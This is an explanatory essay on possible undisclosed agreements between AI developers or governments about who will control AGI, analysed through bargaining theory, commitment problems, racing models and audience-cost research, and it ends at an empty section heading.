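# Undisclosed agreements on who will control advanced AI

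## What such an agreement would be and what is known so far

An undisclosed agreement on the control of advanced AI is a private promise between companies or governments, made before the technology arrives, about who will have power over it. Suppose the two leading AI developers sign a letter promising that whichever of them first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the thinking work people do, will give the other a veto over its use. The two chief executives and their lawyers keep the letter secret from their staff, shareholders and customers, and from every legislature.

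Both companies have a reason to sign the letter, because neither knows which of them will win and it insures them against losing. But by the time the losing company wants to enforce the letter, it will have nothing else to rely on against a company with the most powerful technology in the world.

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed such an agreement between rival developers or between states. AI companies have had private contracts about AGI with their owners or investors.

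### AGI, superintelligence and the transition

AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Some writers use a stricter definition. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, defines it as a system at least as good as the best human specialists at every cognitive task. A system could meet the looser definition well before the stricter one, so a company that had promised its rival a veto "once AGI exists" would have an incentive to insist on the stricter definition.

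Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, but the term has recently become less clear. In September 2026 President Trump told US agencies to call all AI "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). When the United States and China announced a joint dialogue the same month, its subject was "SI" in the American text and "AI" in the Chinese text, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026). A secret agreement that used either term would need to define it.

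The transition is the period in which AI becomes capable enough to shift economic or military power sharply towards whoever controls it. A pre-agreement is a promise, made before the transition, about who will control AI afterwards. It is unclear how much time remains before the transition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, the time to make pre-agreements may already be running out.

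### What there is to control

Control is the power to decide how a system is trained, used, shared or shut down, and who receives the gains. Different parties can hold different parts of it:

- The weights are the numbers that training produces, in effect the model itself. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, or retrain it to remove its safeguards.
- Computing power means the chips and data centers. A developer that rents them depends on its supplier, even if nobody else has the weights.
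- Deployment decisions settle who may use the model, for what purpose, and when to switch it off.
- The gains include profits, new technologies and any military advantage.

The imaginary letter gives the loser a veto over deployment, but no copy of the weights, no chips and no money. The winner could easily evade this promise by secretly running the model inside its own offices. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes this internal use of unreleased models as a known blind spot in many proposals for governing AI. A promise to hand over the weights would be easier to check, because the loser would know whether it had received them, and much harder to take back.

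One reader who replied to Kokotajlo's essay argued that these powers all matter less than the power to choose the superintelligent system's goals, which developers exercise during training. On this view, whoever chose those goals will hold power after the transition, so a veto over use would matter little and a useful agreement would have to be about training. Kokotajlo raises a version of the same problem when he asks whether the system should side with the government or the company's leaders if they disagree.

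"Control" also commonly refers to whether people or machines are in charge, and most public statements of 2026 use it in that sense. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, is one example. The agreements discussed here are about which people would be in charge. Two companies could sincerely promise that humans will always control AI while intending to be the ones who control it.

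### Who might sign

In the letter, the agreement is between two developers. A developer could also make a deal with an investor or parent company, which pays for the computing power and wants to know what it will own if AGI arrives. Google's purchase of DeepMind and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI have both already led to private terms about AGI.

Kokotajlo argues that even company leaders who want to keep AGI for themselves would want the White House on their side, which is a reason to expect deals between developers and governments. If they hid the project from the president, a single whistleblower could alarm the White House into shutting it down. But if they told the president early and asked for help with security, he would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor. The argument assumes that the president accepts the company's account of the risks. Kokotajlo thinks the president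 would lack the expertise to check that account and would not want to bring in many outsiders.

Such an agreement might never be written down. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes a scenario in which a couple of officials visit each leading lab and unofficially ask to follow its progress. Existing export and national security laws serve as an implicit threat, and the officials can ask for more as AGI gets closer. It would be hard for anyone, perhaps including the participants, to say when this became an agreement.

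The same essay describes a scenario for states, in which the United States and China could act together to keep AGI from everyone else, much as Washington and Moscow worked to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They could promise other countries a share of the wealth AGI creates, and those countries would give up any claim to model weights and computing power in return for that promise. The author presents this as a possibility and warns readers not to take it for optimism.

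### Degrees of secrecy

An agreement is undisclosed if its parties hide something about it from anyone it affects who is not a party to it, such as a legislature, a rival, staff, or the public. They may hide the whole agreement, admit that it exists but hide its terms, or publish most of it but hide one side clause.

The clearest recent case of hidden terms is the US government's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models before release. The White House briefed a handful of companies on it in early August 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials told the companies they would not publish the framework but planned a public event to promote it. Nolan found that outsiders did not know which models it covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access to them. Under the president's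 June order, the process for deciding which models are covered may also be classified.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government's list of those records includes the seven-page framework itself. Protect Democracy was able to sue because it knew the framework existed, but outsiders would not know to request an agreement they had never heard of.

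In November, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. The agreement resembles a hidden side clause, but Bessent volunteered the information within days, so it may have been an omission rather than a secret. It still shows that two governments can reach an understanding about powerful AI that does not appear in the official texts.

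Kokotajlo observes that the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb, stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Foreign intelligence services could similarly read a secret agreement on AI long before voters do.

### Control, pace, testing and early access

Most of what companies and governments said to each other about advanced AI in 2026 concerned subjects other than who will control it, such as the pace of development. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In November, OpenAI proposed common thresholds that developers should not cross until they could show adequate safeguards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). An agreement of this type governs when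 a system arrives but need not specify who runs it afterwards.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six companies and President Trump signed in September. By December 3 the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The unpublished White House framework covers testing and early access, which lets some parties see a model before others.

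These promises differ in whether they still matter once the powerful system has passed its tests. The imaginary letter does, because it determines who can say no, but a shared testing standard has no further effect.

An agreement about testing can also give the government some control, though. Under the White House framework, a developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days, and Nolan reports that the developer's own employees would have limited access to it during that time. The government would then hold part of the control over deployment. Amodei has gone further and suggested that the government should have the authority to block training or releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He proposed this veto in public and wants Congress to write it into law, but officials and companies could agree to the same power privately, in a document with "testing" in its title.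 An agreement's title is therefore a poor guide to whether it concerns control.

### Why silence proves little

It is tempting to conclude from the lack of any confirmed agreement that none exists. How far that follows depends on how likely an agreement would have been to come out by now. Call that chance $d$, and let $p$ be the probability one gave to a secret agreement before looking at the news. There are two ways to hear nothing: the agreement exists and has stayed secret, with probability $p(1-d)$, or it does not exist, with probability $1-p$. After hearing nothing, the probability that it exists is

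$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that $p$ is 10%. If an agreement would have had a 90% chance of leaking by now, the absence of a leak lowers the probability that one exists to about 1%. If the chance was only 20%, the probability falls to about 8%. This chance of leaking, $d$, depends on the detection rate, which is the chance that a secret agreement comes to light in a given year, and on the agreement's age, since a letter from last month has had little time to leak.

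Some evidence from 2026 suggests that $d$ is high. Reporters had an outline of the White House framework within days of the briefing. They also learned that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been privately discussing an industry standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. But these matters involved several organizations and many people, and no one can count the secrets that were kept. Kokotajlo expects that only a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the first AGI was safe, and that a company would keep the AGI secret for some months. A letter between two chief executives would involve fewer people. The lack of reports is therefore reasonable evidence against a broad pact among many companies, but almost no evidence against the two-company letter.

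### Three questions

How likely are such agreements? What does their secrecy do to trust and accountability? And when do they break down?

The problem with the letter is that the winner will be strong enough to gain by breaking its promise. The loser can see this in advance, so the two may never reach a bargain that both would have liked. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. An agreement can overcome it by being self-enforcing, which means that a party would lose more than it gained by breaking its promise. A party's cost of breaking, written $C$, is everything it expects to lose by doing so. One part of $C$ is the audience cost, the penalty leaders face at home or abroad for going back on a public promise. Secrecy removes much of that penalty, because an audience can't punish leaders for breaking a promise it never heard.

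No such agreement has been confirmed, so the evidence is indirect. Evidence on how likely these agreements are comes from private contracts inside AI companies, reporting on the talks of 2026, expert forecasts, and historical data on how often states have made secret alliances. The contracts are closest in subject, but they bind a company to its owner or investor, not to a rival. On trust and accountability, theories of commitment predict how hiding a promise affects its credibility, disclosure law determines who has a right to be told, and the archives of the British–American atomic agreements of the 1940s record what happened when two governments kept such a promise from their own legislatures. Evidence on how these agreements break down comes from bargaining theory, the same archives, and studies of cartels, which are secret agreements between companies to fix prices or divide markets.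 The cartel studies include figures such as detection rates, but mostly for cartels that were caught, and no cartel member ever stood to gain as much by cheating as the first company to build AGI might.

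## Bargaining theory: why the winner may break its promise

The imaginary letter between two rival developers is a form of insurance. Suppose each developer has a 50% chance of reaching AGI first, the winner gets a prize worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. Suppose also that each extra unit of the prize matters less to a developer than the one before. Economists often represent this by setting the utility of an amount $x$ (how much it matters to the recipient) equal to $\sqrt{x}$. The full prize then has a utility of 10, and half the prize has a utility of about 7.07, which is much more than half of 10.

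Without a deal, each developer's expected utility is

$$0.5\sqrt{100}+0.5\sqrt{0}=5.$$

If they agree to split the prize equally, and can be sure that someone will enforce the agreement, each gets 50 whatever happens and has a utility of $\sqrt{50}\approx 7.07$. The gamble is worth the same to each developer as a guaranteed 25, since $\sqrt{25}=5$. The deal replaces the gamble with a certain 50, even though the prize is no bigger.

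The parties have to sign before they know who will win, just as a homeowner has to buy insurance before lightning strikes the house. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes this comparison and does a similar calculation for the United States and China. In its example, the winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Utility is logarithmic, so each country values every tenfold increase in resources equally. At even odds, the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give each country 5,000.

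These gains depend on how the parties feel about risk. A developer that valued every unit equally would be indifferent between a certain 50 and an even chance of 100. A developer whose leaders thought second place was worthless might prefer to gamble. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to share that does not depend on disliking risk. If cooperation makes it more likely that the world reaches abundance safely, a smaller fraction of a much larger total could be worth more than what a country should expect to get by trying to win everything.

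### What the winner would hand over

Now take away the guaranteed enforcement. The winner holds a prize $V$ and has promised the loser a share $s$ of it. If it keeps the promise, it is left with $V-sV$. If it breaks the promise, it is left with $V-C$, where $C$ is the cost of breaking. It will therefore pay only if

$$C \ge sV.$$

To make an equal split of 100 credible, $C$ must be at least 50. If $C$ is 10, the winner would break a promise to hand over 50, or even 20, and both developers can work this out before they sign. Only a transfer of 10 or less is credible. With a transfer of 10, expected utility is

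$$0.5\sqrt{90}+0.5\sqrt{10}\approx 6.32.$$

That is still better than no deal. With this modest letter, each developer's position is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 40, up from 25, which is 60% of the gain from a fully enforced equal split. The first few units make a large difference to a loser that would otherwise have nothing, and they matter little to the winner. Weak enforcement is therefore a reason to expect small promises rather than none, and a secret letter that promised half would be less believable than one that promised a tenth.

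The letter described earlier promises a veto over deployment, which is harder to quantify. Here $sV$ is what the winner loses by having to ask permission. For most decisions this might be close to zero, and the winner would ask. It would be largest for the few decisions that could put the rival permanently out of contention, which are the ones the rival wanted a veto over.

A bigger prize makes the problem worse. If $V$ is 1,000 and $C$ is still 10, the largest credible share falls from 10% to 1%. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call this the power shift problem and ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Penalties that look severe today might look trivial to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger, and other countries might no longer be able to impose them. Secrecy lowers $C$ further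 by removing much of the audience cost.

Patell and Guest also describe a type shift problem, in which the people who made the promise may leave office, or may want different things once dominance is within reach. And a party can't easily prove its good faith by making a sacrifice up front, because a country that planned to cheat would be willing to make the same sacrifice. It would gain even more than an honest country from keeping its rivals calm until it had won.

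### How a promise to share changes the race

Sharing the prize could also make the race less dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s_i$ between 0 and 1. Its score is $c-s_i$, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s_i$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

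A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if another team succeeds. The number $e$, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At $e=0$ it does not care who wins, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $s_ie$ to it. But it had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added a risk of $\varepsilon$. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

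$$s_i=\frac{\mu}{en}, \qquad \text{risk of disaster}=1-\frac{\mu}{en},$$

as long as $en$ is greater than $\mu$. Otherwise they take full precautions. With two teams, $\mu=1$ and $e=1$, the risk is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%.

An agreement to share the prize reduces $e$ because it makes losing less bad. Under the letter with a credible transfer of 10, the loser's utility is a third of the winner's ($\sqrt{10}$ against $\sqrt{90}$), so $e$ is two-thirds. The risk with two teams then falls from 50% to 25%. Under an enforced equal split, $e$ is 0 and neither team has any reason to cut corners. The exact figures mean little, since the model reduces years of research to a single choice, but they illustrate how a small transfer could have a large effect on the race. This effect depends on both teams believing the promise, because if they expect the winner to cheat, $e$ goes back to 1.

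*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds profit-sharing to the racing model and finds that firms gain most from agreeing to it when the race is most dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a newer model in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety, also finds that adding firms increases both speed and risk. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Both results suggest that rivals' interest in a deal should grow as the race becomes more crowded and dangerous.

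Armstrong and his co-authors' most surprising result is that information about capabilities can raise the risk. In their two-team example, the risk is 50% when nobody knows anything about capabilities and 67% when each team knows its own. It is also 67% when everyone knows everything, because a leader with a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead. *Information Hazards in AI Races* revisits this result and finds that teams compete less when they discover they are far apart and more when they discover they are close. This complicates the design of a pre-agreement. Each party needs to know how far the other has got to tell when the promise must be kept, but that knowledge could make the race more dangerous if they are close.

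### When one developer pulls ahead

The odds will probably not stay even throughout the race. Suppose one developer's chance of winning rises to $p$ before the transition, when the parties can still leave the deal freely. Its expected utility without a deal is $10p$, while an equal split still gives it 7.07. Once its chance passes about 71%, it would rather have no deal than split equally.

A deal is still possible. The leader will accept any guaranteed share above $100p^2$, and the other developer will accept any share above $100(1-p)^2$.

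| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader will accept | Most its rival will let it have | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| 70% | 49 | 91 | 42 |
| 90% | 81 | 99 | 18 |
| 99% | 98 | just under 100 | 2 |

At 90%, any split that gives the leader between 81 and 99 is better for both than no deal. In theory, then, a leader that wants to abandon an equal split should first propose a new one, and its rival should agree.

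The exact thresholds depend on how much the parties dislike risk. With the logarithmic utility in Forethought's example, an equal split suits both countries as long as each has at least about an 8% chance of winning. But in both versions the room for a deal shrinks as the odds become lopsided, and Forethought shows that, on average, it also shrinks over time. If the leader has a 70% chance of winning today, and next year that chance is equally likely to be 50% or 90%, the room for a deal is 42 today and will be either 50 or 18 next year, an average of 34. The leader may still want to hold out for better terms, but its rival can offer it enough of today's larger surplus to make signing now worthwhile.

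Weak enforcement complicates the renegotiation. If the developers agree on a 90 to 10 split and the underdog wins, it is supposed to hand over 90, but with $C$ at 10 it will not do so. The modest letter, in which the winner hands over 10, is more robust to changing odds than the equal split. The leader prefers to keep that letter until its chance of winning passes about 86%. At 90% it would want to renegotiate, but it would still promise to hand over about 7 in return for the underdog's promise of 10.

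Renegotiation can also fail because the parties disagree about the odds. Suppose the leader believes its chance of winning is 90% and insists on at least 81. If its rival puts that chance at 60%, the rival will let the leader have up to 84, so a deal is just possible. If the rival puts it at 50%, it will let the leader have no more than 75, and talks break down. The rival has little reason to take the leader's word that it is far ahead, since the leader would say so in any case, and real proof might give away the leader's methods. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post about states, points out that satellites can help estimate the capacity of a rival's data centers but can't show what algorithms are running there. A rival company's unreleased models are similarly hard to observe.

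### Fearon and Powell on shifts in power

Political scientists have long studied this kind of bargain to explain why wars happen. War destroys things both sides value, so there should always be a settlement both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that rational states fail to reach one for two main reasons. One is private information about their strength or resolve, which they have an incentive to misrepresent, as in the failed renegotiation above. The other is the commitment problem.

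In his model of preventive war, state A is getting stronger. Its chance of winning a war is $p_1$ now and will be $p_2$ from the next period on. State B could attack now or accept A's demands. A would like to avoid a war while it is weak, so it offers B everything in the first period and promises to be generous later. But once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B would give up to avoid fighting, and B knows it. B attacks in the first period if

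$$\delta p_2-p_1>c_B(1-\delta)^2,$$

where $c_B$ is B's cost of war and $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the states value the next period relative to this one. B attacks, in other words, when its expected decline is large compared with the cost of fighting.

In this model, neither state is malicious, and the two agree about their relative strength and fully understand each other's motives. B fears the peace terms it will have to accept once A is stronger, not a later attack. In the case of the letter, a developer could likewise believe that its rival's chief executive is completely sincere and still doubt the promise, because the doubt comes from the position the winner will be in.

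Fearon's historical example is Russia before the First World War. German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid a preventive attack. But everyone could see that a stronger Russia would press its advantage, so Germany had little reason to believe such a promise. Fearon claims only that this problem made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

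Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism lies behind several kinds of conflict, including preventive wars and surprise attacks. Bargaining fails when power shifts by more, from one period to the next, than the surplus the parties save by not fighting. In the simplest case, where the parties are patient, fighting destroys a fraction $d$ of what is at stake, and one side's chance of winning will rise by $\Delta$, they fight if

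$$\Delta(1-d)>d.$$

If fighting would destroy 20% of what is at stake, a sudden rise of more than 25 percentage points in one side's chance of winning is enough to make bargaining fail. If that chance suddenly jumps from 50% to 100%, bargaining fails unless fighting would destroy at least a third of what is at stake.

Companies do not go to war, but a developer that sees itself falling behind could act while it is still strong by suing, leaking the letter, or pressing the government to stop the leader's training run. By Powell's logic, an agreement may be in the most danger before anyone has broken it, when the trailing party can see that it will soon have no leverage.

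Fearon mentions that the rising side could avoid this problem by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. The leading developer could hand over chips or a copy of the weights now instead of promising a share later, so its rival would not have to rely on its word. But the transfer would also improve the rival's odds of winning. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defense of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. A developer might refuse to share its weights for the same reason.

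### Why repeated dealings may not help

Most promises between companies or between states have no court standing over them, and people keep them anyway because they will need each other again. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, applies this idea to AGI developers. Let $K$ be what a party gets in each round by keeping its promise, $D$ what it gets by breaking it, and $P$ what it gets in later rounds when the others punish it. Cooperation can last if

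$$\delta\ge\frac{D-K}{D-P}.$$

Suppose that after the transition the winner earns 100 a year and owes half of it, so $K$ is 50 and $D$ is 100. If the loser can retaliate and cut the winner's income to 20, the fraction is 0.625, and a reasonably patient winner keeps its promise. If the loser can only cut it to 60, the fraction is 1.25, which $\delta$ can't reach because it is always below 1. Even a very patient winner then breaks its promise, since it earns 60 a year under permanent punishment and only 50 by sharing.

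Young's result assumes that the rounds never end. It also relies on a theorem about perfect monitoring, although the model's audits catch only 80% of cheats. Those assumptions suit a consortium with inspectors better than a private letter. Fearon gives the extreme case of two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to an open fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Promising future cooperation does not help, because whoever is betrayed may not survive.

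A pre-agreement could break down even before the last round. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to AGI and finds that verifying each other's research slows the race during development but makes the final "breakout" stage unstable. Both sides could therefore keep the agreement for a long time and still break it at that stage, because for most of that time cheating could not yet have won the race.

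### If the transition is gradual

All of this assumes that the winner becomes strong enough to ignore everyone else, which may never happen. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether winning the race would let one side dominate the losers completely. Patell and Guest also think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible. They add that even a dominant country would probably face some penalty for breaking its promise, and that it might lose a lot by ruling as a tyrant instead of simply outgrowing its rivals. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, whose author has worked with Guest, is more pessimistic and puts the chance that the first country to build superintelligence alone gains a decisive advantage at more than 50%.

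$C$ can be high even if punishment is uncertain. Suppose there is a 30% chance that others could still take the whole prize away if the winner cheated. With the same square-root utility, cheating gives the winner an expected utility of $0.7\times 10=7$, slightly less than the 7.07 from honoring an equal split. The dislike of risk that made the letter attractive also makes the winner reluctant to break it.

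Gradual change helps too, because the loser can use its leverage more than once. Suppose the prize arrives in ten parts worth 10 each, the winner owes half of each part, and the loser can inflict a loss of 10 every time the winner withholds its share. The winner would gain 5 and lose 10 each time it broke its promise, so it keeps it. If the whole prize arrived at once, the winner would gain 50 by breaking its promise and lose only 10. Powell describes a related result from a later model of Fearon's, in which states bargain over territory that makes them stronger. They never fight as long as each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. A sudden shift in power, such as when one side gains a vital mountain pass, can cause war.

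Forethought proposes that great powers build this into their agreement by growing in proportion and retaliating against each other's small violations. This works only if they can observe each other's capabilities, no single act of cheating can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. The essay concedes that a country might be able to assemble the key technologies in secret.

How well the reply works depends on who has signed. A company that wins the race still answers to a government and depends on suppliers of chips and electricity, so its $C$ should remain substantial unless it becomes more powerful than the state. A state answers to no such authority. The speed of the transition also matters, and the recent acceleration that Amodei described is a reason not to count on a slow one. But it does not show that one developer will end up far ahead, since several could speed up together.

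### Vague triggers and unforeseen cases

A winner that faces a large penalty for breaking its promise may still be able to argue that it has not broken it. The letter takes effect "once AGI exists", and the winner will be the first, and possibly the only, party to know whether that has happened. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone can establish a breach, a penalty of 10 deters about as well as a certain penalty of 5. The largest transfer the winner can credibly promise then falls to about 5, and expected utility at even odds falls from 6.32 to 5.99.

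A vague trigger invites disputes about whether the condition has been met, so the developers could choose one that is easier to check, such as a date, a level of revenue or an amount of computing power. But a date might pass years before AGI arrives, and the winner could avoid meeting a computing threshold by stopping just short of it and making its system more efficient instead. Forethought suggests naming an arbiter in advance, perhaps an AI model that both parties trust. They would then have to agree on the model and on the exact question to ask it.

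Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not settle what should happen in every situation. Any agreement about AGI would be incomplete, because nobody can list all the situations AGI will create. The letter gives the loser a veto over "use" of the system, but it may not cover using the system to train a successor, a government seizing the weights, or a third developer building AGI a month later. If no outsider can rule on what the letter means in such a case, whoever is running the system decides.

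One response is to promise less at first and plan to renegotiate. Forethought points to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. An AI deal could similarly be limited to the next stage of development. But if one side is stronger when they renegotiate, the new terms will reflect that, and much of the insurance is lost. Both sides would also know the date in advance and might race to be ahead by then, which could cause the first deal to collapse too.

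## Theory of secrecy: how hiding a commitment changes trust

The two chief executives who signed the imaginary letter know what it says, so each can judge the other's promise by asking whether the winner would lose at least as much by breaking it as by keeping it ($C \ge sV$). A third developer, a legislature or the companies' own staff can't do this because they don't know the promise exists. Secrecy can therefore strengthen trust between the signatories while weakening outsiders' trust in them, or the reverse.

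### Why a hidden promise has no influence on outsiders

Companies and governments often commit themselves in order to change what others do. Suppose the two signatories, acting as one, could pool their chips in a joint project. A third developer must decide whether to compete with them or settle for a smaller project. In each cell below, the first number is the signatories' payoff and the second is the third developer's.

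| | Third developer settles | Third developer competes |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories pool their chips | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Signatories stay separate | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The numbers come from an abstract example by the economist Kyle Bagwell, which Turocy (2016) works through by computer in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. Pooling lowers the signatories' payoff by 1 whatever the third developer does. The third developer does better by settling if they pool (a payoff of 2 rather than 1) and by competing if they do not (4 rather than 3). If it can see them commit to pooling, it settles and they get 5.

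If the first two developers commit in secret, the third has no reason to expect it, because staying separate gives the two a higher payoff in either column. The third therefore competes, and the two get 3 instead of the 4 they would get without the commitment. The third developer gets only 2 when the commitment is visible and 4 when there is none, so outsiders do not always gain from publicity.

A company might instead try to bind itself through an employee, for example by promising its chief executive a large bonus for honoring the letter. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concludes that such contracts can't work as commitments when rivals can't see them, if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of motivating the employee, and that employer and employee have the same preferences over income and effort. But Katz thinks these conditions will typically fail.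 Terms that a company adopts only to motivate someone or to share risk may then also commit that person in dealings with rivals. A rival could guess at such terms without reading the contract, because it knows why a company would want them. A promise between two competitors to give each other a veto would be much harder to guess.

### Leaks and unreliable reports

Most secrets are only partly kept, and outsiders often have some unreliable information about them. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the follower observes eliminates the advantage of committing first. To see why, suppose everyone were certain the signatories would pool. The third developer would dismiss any report to the contrary as a mistake and settle anyway. The signatories could then get 6 instead of 5 by quietly staying separate, so nobody should be certain that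 they would pool.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this holds only if each player has to pick one action for sure. If players can randomize, there is always an equilibrium (a set of plans that nobody would gain by changing alone) close to full commitment when the noise is small. In the example, let $a$ be the chance that a report about the signatories is accurate. If $a$ is at least 75%, there is an equilibrium in which they pool with probability $a$ and get

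$$5-\frac{1-a}{2a-1}.$$

If reports are 99% accurate, the signatories get 4.99, almost as much as from a public commitment. At 75% accuracy, they get 4.5. If accuracy is between 50% and 75%, the third developer ignores the reports and the signatories are back to 4.

The theory does not determine which equilibrium people would reach, because ignoring the reports remains an equilibrium even when they are very accurate. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports a laboratory test of four versions of a similar game, each with a different signal quality. Experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted. By contrast, *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?* (Schlag and Oechssler, 2000) models players who learn over time, and the advantage of moving first often disappears. The 75% threshold is specific to these payoffs, but a well-sourced leak could plausibly influence a rival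 almost as much as an announcement would.

### How much a public promise adds

Outsiders can also punish a broken promise, provided they knew about it. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis between two states as a war of attrition. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate, and a leader who backs down suffers an audience cost that grows as the public confrontation goes on. Leaders who are bluffing have a reason to back down early, so those who stay in reveal something about their intentions. The audience cost can also grow so large that a leader would rather fight than back down, and if both leaders reach that point, there may be a war that neither wanted at the start.

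If the same logic applies to promises, two developers that published their letter would each raise their own $C$ and could credibly promise each other more. How much more depends on how large audience costs are, which political scientists disagree about.

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs, using experiments inside public opinion surveys. People were given a hypothetical crisis in which the leader, at random, either made a threat and then backed down or stayed out from the beginning. The leader failed to act in both versions, so any difference in approval came from the empty threat. Tomz found audience costs across a wide range of conditions. They rose with the level of escalation and were especially evident among politically active citizens. Preliminary evidence suggested that people minded the damage to their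 country's or leader's reputation abroad.

Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, ran a version of this experiment from the adversary's side. An audience cost can make a threat credible only if the adversary knows about it. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 Americans to imagine that a foreign country wanted the United States to remove a military base. In some versions the country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, and in others the leader made no threat. Respondents then guessed how the leader's own people would react. An empty threat lowered expected approval by 28.6 percentage points. The drop was about the same for a democracy (27.1 points) as for a dictatorship (30.0 points), which suggests that Americans could see a public promise from Beijing as being as binding as one from a democracy.

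A survey can't show whether leaders face such costs in practice, though. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for them in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders rarely made threats clear enough to trap themselves. Domestic audiences cared more about the substance of a policy than about the leader's consistency, and they cared about national honor with or without an explicit threat. The authoritarian governments being threatened also didn't interpret the threats as the theory assumes. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that preferred restraint punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

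One reason to discount this historical evidence is that leaders who expect a heavy penalty for bluffing will avoid it, so historians will find few penalties. Snyder and Borghard acknowledge this problem, so they examined how leaders reasoned during crises as well as how the crises ended. The experiments have a different weakness. Respondents may be reacting to a leader's belligerence in making an empty threat or to the inconsistency of not following through, whereas a developer that broke a promise to share would only have been inconsistent.

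*Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2012) examined a situation closer to that of the letter, testing how people react when a government violates an international agreement. People with firm views on the policy reacted only weakly to the violation itself. A president who broke a public promise to share AGI with China might therefore lose little support at home if most voters had disliked the promise anyway. The president could also say that the system was not really AGI, just as leaders in Snyder and Borghard's account escape their threats by arguing that the other side did something slightly different from what they had warned against. If audience costs are this weak, the signatories lose less by keeping the letter secret than Fearon's model implies.

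### The case for secrecy

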